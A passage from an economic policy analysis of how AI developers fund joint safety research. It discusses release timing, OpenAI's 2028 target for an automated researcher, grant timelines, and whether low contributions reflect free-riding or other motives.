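Release dates allow more time but are easier to move. According to an Axios report republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November that the law could require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would give outside evaluators a predictable period to work in. Without one, a firm asked to pay before a release cannot be sure the date is final.

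In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a more distant date, March 2028, as its target for an automated AI researcher. Methods for supervising such a system are most useful if they are ready before the company relies on it. But OpenAI chose the target itself and may reach it early, late or never, and other developers have their own schedules. Backward induction requires a last round that everyone knows, so it does not apply to the March 2028 target.

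March 2028 is still a useful date for planning. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to get from its second call for proposals to the awards, and the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first grants. If a call for proposals opened in December 2026 and followed either timetable, researchers would have between three and eight months to work before March 2028. A developer that waited until a few months before the target to contribute would therefore pay for research that arrives too late, even if it contributed before the formal deadline.

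The same target also gives developers a reason to wait, because automated researchers could make safety research cheaper. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it already had an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In an independent check in July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

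Neither piece of evidence is specifically about alignment research, but much of that research also involves writing code and running experiments, which probably cost less now than when the AI Safety Fund began. Choosing the right question and recognising a wrong answer seem harder to automate. A company could reasonably postpone a large set of routine tests while paying now for work on how to check what automated researchers produce. Falling costs would be a less convincing excuse for postponing both.

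### Why low giving does not prove free-riding

The joint funds are small, and several large developers appear to have given them nothing. This is what free-riding would look like, but low giving alone does not prove that a firm is holding back because others will pay. Several other explanations fit the same record:

- **Spending in-house.** Much safety research needs unreleased models, which outside grantees usually can't use. OpenAI describes its support for the Alignment Project as a complement to its internal work.
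- **Low valuations.** A company may expect so little from the research that it would pay little even if nobody else paid anything.
- **Slow administration.** A company has little reason to top up a fund that has not spent its first contributions.
- **Disagreement about joint action.** Zuckerberg openly opposes industry-wide coordination, so Meta's absence may reflect his view of who should be responsible for safety.
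- **Waiting.** A firm may expect cheaper research, new philanthropic money or a law that obliges everyone to pay.

Legal caution is a sixth possibility for work on unreleased models, though a weak one for grants to outsiders.

Companies' views on compulsory payments would help to separate some of these explanations. A free-rider might refuse to pay voluntarily but support a rule that made every developer pay, because it would gain from the extra research. A firm that places little value on the research would oppose both voluntary and compulsory payments. Amodei has said that only a legal mandate can make all companies comply with safety rules, which resembles the free-rider's position, but he was writing about the pace of development, not research dues. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" and argues that large companies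 can absorb the fixed costs of regulation more easily than small ones. A large developer might therefore support compulsory dues because they would burden its rivals.

A better test would be for an organiser to ask each developer privately how much it would pay if the others matched its contribution, and how much if they did not. A free-rider that values the research should promise more if the others match it. A company that does all its safety work in-house, or places little value on the joint project, should give roughly the same low answer to both questions. The answers would have to be binding, since a company that only wants to look cooperative could otherwise promise a large sum and expect the others to refuse.
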